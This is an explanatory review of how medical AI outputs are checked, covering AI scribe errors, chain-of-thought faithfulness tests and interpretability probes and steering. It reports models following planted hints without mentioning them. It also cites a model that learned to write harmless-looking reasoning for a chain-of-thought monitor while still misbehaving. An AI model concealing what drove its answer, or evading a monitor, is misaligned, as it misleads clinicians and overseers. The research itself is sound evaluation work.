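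Checking a statement such as "No known allergies" requires searching the patient's record for evidence against it, because no single entry proves it. *VERGE* (2026), a system that finds symptoms of colorectal cancer in notes, similarly accepts a negative finding only after searching the note again for contrary evidence.

### Note-writing tools in 2026

Omissions are also a weakness of commercial tools. HealthDay's *ACP* (2026) reports a comparison of 11 AI scribes with 18 human note-takers on recordings of five standardised cases. Raters who didn't know who had written each note preferred the human notes in all five cases. The gap was widest for acute back pain, where the human notes averaged 43.8 out of 50 and the AI notes 20.3. Across all cases, the AI notes fell furthest behind the human notes on thoroughness.

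Other errors reverse the meaning of a finding. In the experiments by Asgari and colleagues, 56 of the 191 inventions did this. Digital Trends' *UK health advocates warn AI transcription tools could put patients at risk* describes a patient whose scan showed no demyelination (damage to the covering of nerves) but whose AI-written record listed it as present. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, a scribe that took medication histories from video got only 46 of 2,160 data points wrong, but one of those errors was recording a prawn allergy as no known allergy. A claim-by-claim check could catch such reversals if it had the scan report or the recording as well as the finished note.

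### Errors that later notes repeat

An uncaught error becomes part of the record that software uses to check the next note. Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, tested this by planting an unconfirmed diagnosis, worded as a possibility, in the records of MIMIC-III patients. Gemma 4, a current open model, then summarised each hospital stay. The planted diagnosis appeared in 24.6% of its summaries when it was related to the patient's main illness and 16.1% when it wasn't. Other models' rates ranged from 2.5% to 31.2%.

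When the models repeated a planted diagnosis, they almost always kept it worded as a possibility, and standard quality scores didn't change. A clinician reviewed 24 cases and judged only 14 of the planted diagnoses to be genuine errors. Seven of those 14 reached the summary, and the clinician thought five of the seven were likely to lead to unnecessary tests or a change in care. VeriFact would probably pass all seven, since it treats the record as true.

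Copying also makes the rule of trusting the latest entry unreliable. Suppose an eye clinic copied the woman's old medicine list into a note in April 2026. Two of the three entries about her anticoagulant, including the newest, now list warfarin. The cardiologist's note is still the best evidence, because it records a decision to change the drug, while the eye clinic only repeated a list. Software can help by counting copies as one entry, linking to the earliest one, and labelling text that a model wrote. When the sources still conflict, the doctor should ask the patient or the pharmacy what she takes.

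### Claims that rest on several entries

Some correct statements appear nowhere in the record. Chronic kidney disease means reduced kidney function or other signs of kidney damage for at least three months, so one eGFR of 28 doesn't establish it, but two low results four months apart do. Dua and colleagues count a fact as supported only if a single passage in the notes fully backs it, so their method would class a diagnosis inferred from two separate results as unsupported.

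The strictness of the checker can greatly change the results. In *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026), a literal checker flagged 35.2% of the claims in AI-written notes as invented, while human annotators flagged 10.4%. When its instructions allowed for clinical inference, the checker flagged 9.1%. But the checker and the annotators may not have flagged the same claims, and a lenient checker may accept an inference that is reasonable but false, such as the septic shock that supposedly led to intubation.

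A reviewer can judge an inference more easily if the software links it to every entry it is based on, such as both low kidney results. *VERGE* first checks whether the note supports a claim, then separately checks whether the claim makes clinical sense.

### How many links to show

VeriFact may retrieve 50 facts for each claim, so a summary with 30 claims could come with 1,500 links, more than any doctor will open. The clinicians who labelled VeriFact's data spent about 2.4 minutes on each judgment. They had to search the notes of patients they had never met, so a treating doctor with a direct link would be faster. But checking two claims at the labellers' pace would take longer than the time Stanford's own discharge-summary tool saved physicians. TechTarget reports an average saving of 2.9 minutes per summary, which was not statistically significant.

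In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues (2025) gave eight physicians summaries of heart failure patients' records, with references to the source notes at the end. The physicians took an average of 9.5 minutes to answer 19 questions about each patient with a summary and 10.3 minutes without one, a difference that could easily be chance. Their accuracy was about the same either way. When they had a summary, they answered 69.5% of the questions from it alone. They valued the references but disliked scrolling to the bottom to find them. They asked to see the source by hovering over a statement, and to know who had written the original information.

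These requests suggest showing fewer links and putting more information in each. A claim that affects treatment could have a visible link to the entry that best supports it, with the date and author, and another to any entry that contradicts it. The reviewer can click to see the other entries. For "She takes warfarin", the reviewer needs the general practitioner's note and the cardiologist's. A third link, to the eye clinic's copy, would only make the wrong answer look better supported.

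## Testing whether the stated reasoning produced the answer

A doctor who follows every link in a reply about the woman on warfarin can confirm her kidney result and the guideline's limit, but still not know whether either one led the model to choose fosfomycin. The model's chain of thought may include a reason, but a researcher has to change something and run the model again to find out what the answer depended on.

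### Changing the reasoning, the case or the prompt

| Change | Example | If the answer changes | If the answer stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit or delete a step in the model's reasoning | Replace "eGFR 28" with "eGFR 75" in the reasoning and let the model finish | The answer depends on the written text | The model may have settled on the answer before writing, or the other steps may be enough |
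| Change a fact in the case | Give the woman a normal eGFR | The fact influenced the answer | The fact may be irrelevant, or another fact may be enough without it |
| Plant a hint | Add "I was thinking of nitrofurantoin" | The hint influenced the answer, and an explanation that omits it is incomplete | The model resisted, so there is no influence for the explanation to admit or hide |

The researcher also has to check whether the explanation changes along with the answer. Even if it does, the test is evidence for one cause and can't rule out causes that nobody thought to test. There is also no correct explanation to compare the model's with, which *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) gives as the reason researchers work from inputs and outputs.

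A model's answers also vary from run to run. If a model recommends fosfomycin in 18 of 20 runs on the original case and 16 of 20 on the altered one, chance could easily explain the difference, but a fall to 5 of 20 would be hard to attribute to chance. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a further problem with editing the reasoning. A chain of thought with a step missing may be text the model would never write, and the answer may change because the text is strange, whether or not the step mattered.

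### Removing the evidence a model cites

Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 MedQA exam questions. Their prompt asked for an answer and up to five reasoning steps, each with a phrase copied exactly from the question. Software then replaced one copied phrase at a time with the word "REDACTED" and asked the question again. The researchers called a step causal if removing its phrase changed the answer. For each question they calculated the share of removals with a given effect, and then averaged over questions:

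causal density = share of removals that change the answer, averaged over all questions

damage = share of removals that make the answer wrong, averaged over questions the model first got right

rescue = share of removals that make the answer right, averaged over questions the model first got wrong

Suppose the warfarin case is a multiple-choice question with fosfomycin as the correct answer. The model picks fosfomycin and gives five steps.

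| Phrase the step quotes | Answer after removing it |
|---|---|
| "takes warfarin" | Fosfomycin |
| "eGFR of 28" | Nitrofurantoin |
| "74-year-old" | Fosfomycin |
| "burning when she urinates" | Fosfomycin |
| "no fever" | Fosfomycin |

One removal in five changes the answer, so the causal density is 0.2. The damage is also 0.2, and the question doesn't count towards rescue because the model began with the right answer. By this measure, warfarin didn't contribute to the answer, but the kidney result may have been enough without it.

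Suppose the model wrongly picks trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole on a second question. One of five removals changes the answer to fosfomycin, which is correct, and another changes it to nitrofurantoin, which is wrong. The causal density is 0.4 and the rescue is 0.2. Over the two questions, the density averages 0.3, and damage and rescue are each 0.2. Afolabi and colleagues subtract rescue from damage to get a net effect, which is 0 here.

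| | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before removal | 92% | 86% | 89% |
| Average accuracy after removal | 90% | 78% | 84% |
| Causal density | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Damage | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Rescue | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Net effect (95% interval) | −0.28 (−0.54 to −0.02) | −0.04 (−0.16 to 0.09) | −0.16 (−0.40 to 0.07) |

Claude lost 1 point of accuracy according to the paper's text, but 8 points according to its table. The damage and rescue rates imply a loss of about 8 points, so the table is probably right. The net effects also differ from damage minus rescue by up to 0.03, and the paper doesn't explain why.

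### What the removals measured

Removing steps harmed more answers than it helped for all three models, which is why accuracy fell. Afolabi and colleagues read the negative net effects as a sign that removals helped more often than they harmed, and so that the explanations often did not reflect how the models decided. The first part of that reading is wrong because the damage and rescue rates are based on different numbers of questions. ChatGPT's damage rate of 0.05 applies to the 92 questions it first got right, which amounts to 4.6 questions, while its rescue rate of 0.31 applies to the 8 it first got wrong, which amounts to 2.5.

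The second part is doubtful too. If removing a phrase corrects a wrong answer, the phrase influenced that answer, so it meets the study's own definition of a causal step. A model's wrong answers are also probably less certain than its right ones, so any disturbance is more likely to change them. A high rescue rate could therefore come from uncertainty even if every explanation were faithful. Also, only ChatGPT's interval excludes zero.

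The low causal density, about 10%, would be better evidence if each removal had eliminated the fact from the case. In the paper's example, a baby has silver hair and repeated infections. Software removed "recurrent bacterial infections", but the next sentence still described several hospital stays for bacterial infections. Exam questions often contain several clues to one diagnosis, so the model can lose any one of them and still answer correctly. The researchers acknowledge that single removals give a lower bound on causal density. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) make the same criticism in *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, arguing that removing one step can't distinguish an unnecessary step from a redundant one.

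The software also changed the question rather than the reasoning, and the model wrote new steps after each removal. The experiment therefore tests whether the facts a model cites affect its answer, but it can't show whether the written steps produced that answer.

Afolabi and colleagues adapted the method from *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024), which found that faithfulness varied with the kind of explanation, the model and the task. Results on exam questions may therefore not hold for hospital notes. Jiang and colleagues found no other clinical study that removes steps in this way.

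### Following a hint without mentioning it

The same team got much clearer evidence by adding a line such as "Hint: the correct answer is B" to each of the 100 questions and asking the models for two to four sentences of reasoning. When the hint was wrong, ChatGPT followed it 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%. Accuracy fell from 91% to 26% for ChatGPT, 89% to 20% for Claude and 87% to 13% for Gemini.

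When the hint was wrong, Claude mentioned it in 51 of its 100 explanations. Software found no mention of it in any of ChatGPT's or Gemini's explanations. Claude followed the wrong hint about 80% of the time, whether or not it mentioned it. When the hint was correct, Claude never mentioned it, even in the 11 cases where the hint had changed its answer.

The software searched for set phrases and discarded mentions such as "despite the hint", so it may have missed some mentions of the hint. The models may also have treated the line as an answer key, which is a stronger cue than a doctor's passing remark, and it may have been reasonable to follow it. But a reader of the explanation would have seen a few sentences of medical argument for a wrong answer, with no mention of where the answer came from.

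In another experiment, the prompt opened with three example questions whose correct answer was always option B. Barez and colleagues cite earlier work in which this kind of ordering lowered the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by as much as 36%, though the models' explanations never mentioned it. The newer models wrongly chose B only 1% or 2% of the time. The ordering hardly influenced them, so the fact that their explanations didn't mention it doesn't show whether those explanations were faithful.

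### What readers could judge

Afolabi and colleagues also had each model answer 30 posts from r/AskDocs. Five physicians and ten lay people rated the answers from 1 to 5 without knowing which model wrote them.

| Mean rating | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians: medical accuracy | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
| Physicians: completeness | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 |
| Physicians: logical consistency | 4.10 | 4.06 | 4.02 |
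| Physicians: potential harm (lower is better) | 1.69 | 2.03 | 2.04 |
| Lay people: trustworthiness | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Lay people: ease of understanding | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |

Physicians saw clear differences in accuracy and completeness among the three models, but lay people trusted all three almost equally. For Gemini, lay people tended to put more trust in the answers that physicians rated as more accurate, with a correlation of 0.47. For ChatGPT and Claude, the correlation was close to zero. Lay people found ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians rated them as more accurate or complete. These correlations are rough because the study used only 30 posts per model and raters agreed only moderately.

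The paper's abstract describes the physicians' ratings as assessments of faithfulness, but they measure quality and plausibility. The physicians saw only the finished text, from models prompted to answer concisely and without unnecessary detail. They rated the models almost identically on logic but differently on accuracy, so a well-argued answer is not a reliable sign of a correct one.

### Facts that sway an answer unmentioned

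Facts already in a case, like hints a researcher adds, can also influence an answer without appearing in its explanation. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from hiring. GPT-3.5 compared a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job and preferred the woman in 74% of 100 runs. When the researchers swapped only the candidates' genders, it preferred the woman, now the older candidate, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and personality but never gender.

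Their method looks for such gaps systematically. A second language model lists the facts in a question and writes versions in which one fact has a different value or is missing. The tested model answers every version several times. For each fact, the researchers then estimate two quantities:

causal effect = average KL divergence between the model's answers to the altered versions and to the original

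stated effect = share of explanations, over the original and altered versions, that present the fact as an influence

The faithfulness score for a question is the correlation between these two quantities across its facts. A score of 1 means the explanations cite facts in proportion to their influence. Because running every version many times takes a lot of computation, a statistical model pools results for similar facts across questions.

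For the warfarin case, with the doctor's remark about fosfomycin included, the estimates might be:

| Fact | Causal effect | Stated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney function | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Doctor's remark | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Warfarin | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Age | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The correlation is about 0.18. If the explanations mentioned the remark 90% of the time and warfarin 10% of the time, the correlation would be 0.99. The table is more useful to a hospital than the score, because it shows that a doctor's suggestion can change this model's answer without being mentioned in the explanation. The hospital could then tell doctors to ask the model for advice before giving their own view.

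Matton and colleagues applied the method to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On medical questions, they found that some of the models' explanations were misleading about which evidence had influenced the answer. All three models are now old, but researchers can use the method on current ones because it doesn't require access to a model's weights.

Medical facts are harder to change one at a time than job candidates' genders. Laboratories calculate eGFR from creatinine, so changing only the eGFR to normal in a chart with high creatinine creates a contradiction, and the model may react to that contradiction. Redundant information in the chart could also explain the small causal effect of warfarin in the table.

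### When asking for reasoning changes the answer

Some hospitals may ask a model to reason step by step just so that doctors can see an explanation, but this can change the answer. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) compared 95 models on 87 tasks based on real clinical text in nine languages. Each model did every task twice, once prompted for the answer alone and once prompted to reason before answering. Scores fell with reasoning for 82 models (86.3%). GPT-4o dropped from 44.2 to 40.7 and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 44.8 to 43.3. Most of the 13 models that improved gained less than a point.

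The loss was larger for weaker models and for longer reasoning, and smaller when the reasoning kept to the medical concepts in the source text. Errors were more common where the reasoning contained numbers and abbreviations. An expert who reviewed the reasoning also found that the models sometimes treated past conditions as current, like concluding from an old medicine list that the woman still takes warfarin.

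The consistent drop in scores is evidence that the reasoning text affects the answer. A model asked to explain its answer may therefore give a different one than it otherwise would have. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and the stronger ones lost less, which suggests that the drop may have shrunk since. A hospital can measure the drop by running its own test cases with and without the request for an explanation.

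### Using the reasoning or deferring to it

Editing a model's reasoning comes closest to testing whether that reasoning produced the answer, but the model may follow the edited text merely because it is in the prompt. Bhowal, Gir Mahanta and colleagues (2026), in *Position, Not Provenance*, tried to separate these two possibilities in LLaVA-Med and MedGemma, two small models that answer questions about medical images. They used GPT-4o-mini to change one clinical detail in a model's own reasoning, such as the presence of a mass or the side of the body, and to record the answer the edited version implied. They counted the model as using its reasoning only if it switched to that answer.

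The researchers gave each model the same edited text in two ways. One prompt labelled the text as evidence and told the model to trust it. The other put the text where the model's own reasoning would be, so that the model only had to write the answer. LLaVA-Med followed the edit 33.3% of the time when it was labelled as evidence and 73.5% when it replaced the model's reasoning. For MedGemma, the figures were 55.9% and 61.6%. Rewording the reasoning without changing any clinical detail altered at most 3.3% of answers. If the researchers had used only the evidence prompt, they would have concluded that LLaVA-Med mostly ignores its own reasoning.

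MedGemma changed 55.9% of its answers when instructed to trust the evidence and 46.9% without that instruction, so the instruction accounted for about a sixth of the apparent effect. Removing it made no clear difference for LLaVA-Med. MedGemma changed its answer slightly more often when the label credited the text to a senior radiologist than when it credited a medical student.

When the edited text was given as evidence, both models followed edits about left and right less often than edits to any other clinical detail, at 3.4% for LLaVA-Med and 26.3% for MedGemma. When the edited text replaced the models' own reasoning, these figures rose to 17.2% and 47.4%, compared with 86.0% and 74.3% for edits about whether something was present. In that setting, MedGemma followed edits about density and location even less often than edits about left and right. A reader who corrects the side in such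 a model's reasoning cannot count on the answer changing to match. The left-right figures come from only 29 edits for LLaVA-Med and 38 for MedGemma.

LLaVA-Med's reasoning averaged 10.7 words, and one example only describes the outline of the heart as enlarged. If the question is whether the heart is enlarged, editing that sentence is close to editing the answer. The experiment is good evidence that these models use such short statements, but weaker evidence that they use longer reasoning, such as a page-long argument about antibiotics.

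### Is a chain of thought an explanation?

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought cannot count as an explanation until someone has tested it. They set four conditions: each step must affect the conclusion, the conclusion must depend on the stated reasoning, the reasoning must include every critical cause, and the steps must be sound. The last condition is odd, as they partly concede, because an accurate account of bad reasoning is still a faithful explanation. It may even be the most useful kind for a doctor, since it exposes the mistake.

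In one test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged a planted answer about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In other experiments, models made an error in one step and used the correct value later without comment. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by a kind of lookup of approximate sums, but then described carrying digits. Researchers discovered the mismatch from measurements inside the model, since the description itself was coherent.

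The paper also offers a reason to expect such gaps. A network performs many computations in parallel, while text presents one step at a time. Several of these computations may lead to the same answer, and the text describes at most a few of them. This would also explain why deleting a step so often leaves the answer unchanged.

The concern applies to much of the medical literature. Barez and colleagues examined 1,000 papers on chain of thought, most from mid-2024 to mid-2025. Of the 35 about medical AI, 14 based a method or safety argument on the assumption that the chain of thought reflects what the model computes.

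Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that hint tests measure whether a model reports a known influence, which is narrower than faithfulness. An explanation has to leave things out, and one that omits a hint may still describe reasoning that the model used. They took explanations that had failed a hint test and replaced them with three dots. In many settings, more than 20% of the answers changed, and up to 60% did for one small model. In those cases, the text had affected the answers even though it didn't mention the hint.

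They also sampled many explanations for each question and estimated the chance that at least one of k would mention the hint:

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Here n is the number of runs in which the model followed the hint, c is the number of those runs that mention the hint, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, one small model approached 0.9 with 16 explanations, while the other two stayed below 0.5. When the hint was hidden in metadata or a pattern of black squares, sampling more explanations barely helped the small models.

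Zaman and Srivastava take the rising curve as a sign that the explanations were incomplete, not unfaithful. But faithful@k has to rise with k whenever some explanations mention the hint and others don't, whatever the reason. If one explanation in ten mentions the hint, a set of 16 will include at least one that does more than 80% of the time, but a doctor who reads a single explanation won't see the hint mentioned 90% of the time.

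Their strongest evidence comes from mediation analysis, which splits a hint's influence into a part that passes through the reasoning and a part that bypasses it:

direct effect = P(hinted answer | hint, original reasoning) − P(hinted answer | no hint, original reasoning)

indirect effect = P(hinted answer | no hint, reasoning written after the hint) − P(hinted answer | no hint, original reasoning)

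Suppose a model gives nitrofurantoin a probability of 10% for the woman on warfarin. Adding the remark "I was thinking of nitrofurantoin" while keeping the original reasoning raises this to 30%, a direct effect of 20 points. Removing the remark but using the reasoning the model wrote after seeing it gives 45%, an indirect effect of 35 points. The remark can therefore affect the answer mostly through reasoning that never mentions it, perhaps because the model now plays down the kidney result in that reasoning.

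For the professor's opinion, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions. The questions were not medical, and the grader that looked for mentions of the hint found only 31% of the real mentions. The researchers repeated the deletion test on explanations without any of the hint's words and reached the same conclusion.

This evidence refutes the claim that a chain of thought which omits a hint must have played no part in producing the answer. It doesn't help the doctor much, because reasoning that passes on the influence of a remark while citing only clinical facts still hides the reason for the advice. Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, and they still recommend chains of thought for communication and monitoring. Both papers call for causal tests. The value of an untested explanation remains in dispute,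 but in medicine the harm a hidden influence can do favours the stricter view.

Barez and colleagues discuss two further defences. One is that a textbook explanation helps a doctor check an answer even if the model reached it another way. They reply that it can also encourage too much trust and hide a systematic error, which seems right for a tool that hundreds of doctors use every day. The other is that a model needs its written steps to solve hard problems, so the text must be part of the computation. They accept that this can happen, but a model might rely on its written steps in one context and write steps that don't affect its answer in another, so researchers have to test each kind of task.

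### Scoring the reasoning on the page

Medical schools have long graded how students write up their reasoning, and researchers are now adapting those methods to language models. Jiang and colleagues review a line of instruments that began with IDEA, which scores a student's summary of the case, list of possible diagnoses and explanation. Agreement between raters was moderate (0.53 to 0.64, where 1 is perfect), and a revised version reached 0.84. But even the revised version measures only how well someone writes down their reasoning. Its scores reflect how students really thought only if they describe their thinking accurately, and that is not a safe assumption for a language model.

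*A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) proposes seven domains for scoring a model's answer from 1 to 5: factual accuracy, reasoning process, diagnostic reasoning, use of time, uncertainty, safety and communication. The reasoning process has separate scores for whether each step follows from the evidence, whether the steps connect, whether they are relevant, and whether any critical step is missing. An explanation that leaves out several critical points, such as a contraindication and a diagnosis the doctor must not miss, gets 1 for completeness. Nobody has yet tested whether two raters would give the same scores.

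A hospital can use such a rubric to judge whether a model's argument is good enough to act on. The researchers note that a score is not evidence of the model's internal process. Physicians could reasonably give a 5 for completeness and accuracy to an argument for fosfomycin that covers the warfarin interaction, the kidney limit for nitrofurantoin and the need for an INR check, even if the model chose the drug because the doctor had suggested it. The explanation "I chose fosfomycin because you suggested it" might be entirely faithful but would deserve a very low score for reasoning.

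Using these scores as a training reward could widen the gap. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment in which developers rewarded a model partly on what a monitor detected in its chain of thought, and the model learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while continuing to misbehave. A medical model rewarded for well-argued explanations could likewise learn to write them for whatever answer it was going to give.

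Jiang and colleagues therefore want faithfulness tested in separate experiments that change the evidence or the reasoning. Asking the model whether it would have answered differently without the doctor's remark is a poor substitute, though it takes much less work. In a study they cite, models often mispredicted how a change to the prompt would affect their own answers.

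## Looking for reasons inside the model

A model's written reasoning can leave out what caused its answer, so some researchers instead study the numbers the model computes as it produces the answer.

### From symptoms to a question

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, every token has a list of several thousand numbers, called its activation, which later layers use and add to. Researchers look in these lists for features, patterns that appear whenever the text concerns a particular thing, such as pregnancy or high blood pressure.

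In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used features to study how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku handled a short medical case. A woman who is 30 weeks pregnant has severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure is 162/98 and her liver enzymes are slightly raised. The model had to name one other symptom to ask about. Its two most likely answers were visual disturbances and protein in the urine, both signs of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy.

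Features that normally respond to the word "pre-eclampsia" were active, although the word does not appear in the prompt. The researchers found that pregnancy contributed most to activating them, followed by blood pressure and then the other findings. The pre-eclampsia features activated features for other symptoms of the condition, including the two most likely answers. Features for gallbladder and bile-duct disease, an alternative explanation for the pain, were also active.

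The researchers then suppressed the pre-eclampsia features and ran the model again. The features for associated symptoms became inactive, and the most likely answer became decreased appetite, a common symptom of gallbladder disease. This is good evidence that the pre-eclampsia features influenced the model's choice of question. Pre-eclampsia also appeared in the model's written rationale, so in this case the stated reason matched at least part of the cause.

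In another, less clear case, a 45-year-old man had worsening breathlessness and swollen ankles, and the model asked about chest pain. Features for heart failure received input from both symptoms, as a doctor would expect. Features for a blocked blood supply to the heart also pushed the model towards asking about chest pain, but they received only weak input from the case. The researchers could not tell whether the model was weighing one diagnosis against the other. They estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples are successes with textbook symptoms.

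### How the methods work

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. It computes:

probability = σ( w · h + b )

Here h is the activation, w and b are numbers the probe learns, and σ is the logistic function. A researcher could train a probe on notes labelled by whether the patient takes warfarin and test it on new notes. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about warfarin.

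Someone has to decide in advance what a probe should look for. A sparse autoencoder can turn up patterns that nobody thought to label. It is a second network, which rewrites each activation as a small number of active features and then rebuilds the activation from them:

z = ReLU( W_enc h + b_enc )

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

loss = |h − ĥ|² + λ Σ zᵢ

ReLU turns negative numbers into 0. Each number in z is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of W_dec is the direction in which that feature changes the activation. The first part of the loss penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises using many features, and λ sets the balance between them. Some versions instead keep only the k strongest features.

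Features come without names, so people or another model look at what activates each one and propose a name. In *MedSAE*, Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues (2025) had Google's MedGemma name features in a chest X-ray model and then pick out the images that matched each name. MedGemma picked correctly more than 70% of the time for only 21 distinct names, and guessing would be correct 50% of the time. The team says medical experts still need to check the names.

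An attribution graph shows how features in earlier layers affect later features and the next token. To build one, Lindsey and colleagues trained a substitute with 30 million features for part of the network, then calculated how strongly each active feature influenced the others. The substitute is imperfect, so the graph includes error terms that nobody can interpret. The graph also does not explain the model's attention, the part of the network that moves information between tokens. It is therefore a hypothesis about how the original model works.

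Steering can test such a hypothesis by changing the activation while the model runs:

h′ = h + α v

Here v is the direction of a feature or concept and α is the strength of the change. A negative α weakens the concept, as in the pre-eclampsia experiment.

### Information that is present but unused

Suppose a probe detects warfarin in the model's activations when the junior doctor asks about the 74-year-old woman. This would be expected, because her chart lists the drug. The model might still recommend fosfomycin for every woman with a bladder infection, whether or not she takes warfarin. To test whether the warfarin signal affects the recommendation, a researcher has to change the signal and see whether the recommendation changes.

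An edit inside the model can change its answer without showing how the model normally arrives at an answer. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes an experiment in which an edit changed the answer through a route that had been inactive until the researchers intervened. An edit that leaves the answer unchanged is also ambiguous, because a second route may carry the same information.

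The survey therefore says that a successful edit is not enough to claim a mechanism has been found. Researchers should also change the meaning of the input, control for errors in the autoencoder's reconstruction and test alternative routes. The survey also reports that some interpretability scores are about the same for features from networks with random weights, so a convincing name for a feature is weak evidence that training produced it.

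### Seventeen disease groups in eleven models

In the largest of the medical studies here, Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, looked for broad disease groups in 11 open models from the Qwen and Gemma families. They used 8,617 hospital discharge notes from MIMIC-IV, a successor to MIMIC-III. Medical coders had already assigned each note a main diagnosis from ICD-9, a system of diagnosis codes, and the researchers sorted these codes into 17 groups, such as circulatory or digestive disease. They calculated a direction for each group C:

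v_C = W_dec × ( mean z over notes in C − mean z over notes outside C )

Suppose a feature for urinary symptoms averages 0.8 in notes about urinary disease and 0.1 in all others, while a feature for fever averages 0.2 in both. The first gets a weight of 0.7 and the second gets 0. The direction is the sum of the features' own directions, each multiplied by its weight.

The team measured separability with the AUC, the chance that a random note from the group scores higher than a random note from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5. The best single feature for each group reached an AUC of 0.80 to 0.92 in the Qwen models and 0.70 to 0.90 in the Gemma models, on notes the team had not used to choose the feature. A full probe reached 0.90 to 0.93 in 10 of the 11 models.

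However, the notes included the section that states the discharge diagnosis. The groups were also almost as easy to separate in the earliest layers as in later ones, which one would expect if the features partly reflected the words on the page. The features did respond to more than a disease's name, since a bare diagnosis activated only two or three of the ten best features for its group. Notes from a neighbouring disease group activated fewer than one. Repeating the test without the diagnosis section would show how much the features depend on it.

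To test for a causal effect, the researchers asked each model to choose the letter of the correct disease group and added that group's direction to the last token's activation. In Qwen3-8B, this raised the probability of the correct letter from 0.376 to about 0.445. Random directions of the same strength also raised it slightly, so 0.044 of the increase was specific to the disease group. Adding the direction that most directly favours the answer letter did not reproduce the effect, so the disease direction did not work merely by favouring a letter.

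The effect was clear in all five Qwen models. In the six Gemma models it was below 0.02, two of the confidence intervals included zero, and random directions did at least as well in two models. The paper describes a control that builds directions from shuffled disease labels but gives no separate result for it.

The study found that information present in a model's activations can have little effect on its answers. The disease group was about equally easy to read from the activations at two depths in Qwen3-8B, but going from the weakest to the strongest steering changed the probability of the right letter by 0.283 at one depth and by only 0.022 at the other. The activations of the medical model II-Medical-8B separated the groups well, yet it gave the same letter for about 98% of notes. Steering raised its probability of answering correctly from 0.062 to 0.135, which is still poor.

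The sizes the paper lists for the 17 groups add up to 9,217 notes instead of 8,617. The printed prompt also gives 11 of the groups the wrong ICD-9 codes. For example, it assigns codes 390 to 459, which cover circulatory diseases, to the sense organs. If the models received this prompt, the mismatched codes may have lowered their scores before steering.

### Better diagnoses and clinicians' preferences

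The team next steered three models while they wrote a diagnosis for each of 1,624 notes. Steering raised the share of answers in the correct disease group by 1.1 and 2.3 percentage points for two Qwen models and by 1.2 points for a Gemma model, though the Gemma result could be chance. For Qwen3-8B, the reported figures imply that steering corrected about 46 answers and made about 28 correct ones wrong.

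These gains came from steering each note towards its correct disease group. The researchers argue that a hospital often knows the relevant specialty from the department. This argument is reasonable for a cardiology clinic but less so for an emergency department. A prompt can supply the same information. In the multiple-choice task, telling models they were specialists in the right field raised accuracy by 2.9 to 11.2 points.

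Finally, the team tested whether activations could predict which answers clinicians prefer. Qwen3.5-27B answered 38 orthopaedic cases from HealthBench with no assigned role, as a specialist in the right field, and as a specialist in another field. A senior orthopaedic resident and a medical student rated the answers. The team predicted in advance that the raters would prefer whichever answer in each pair had the more active musculoskeletal direction.

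Leaving out ties, this prediction was right for 55.7% of 194 judgments, which could be chance. It was right for 66% of judgments in the half with the largest differences in activation, and for 76% in the top quarter (38 of 50). Both raters judged the same answers, so these are fewer than 50 independent results. Simply counting orthopaedic words might predict the raters' choices just as well. A model told to act as a blood specialist wrote about blood disease in orthopaedic cases, which would make the musculoskeletal direction less active and the answer less useful. When the researchers compared only answers with no role and answers from the right specialist, the prediction did no better than chance.

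The raters preferred the answers the model gave without a role to those it gave while playing the right specialist, by 41 to 23. Some of the role-playing answers included invented details, such as vital signs that nobody had measured.

### Hazards the model did not report

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked whether reading a model's activations helps people correct its mistakes. They gave two models 400 patient messages and case descriptions. Physicians had judged that 144 of these contained a hazard, such as an allergic reaction or a dangerous drug interaction. Qwen 2.5 7B reported 65 of the 144 hazards, or 45%. A probe on its activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUC of 0.982.

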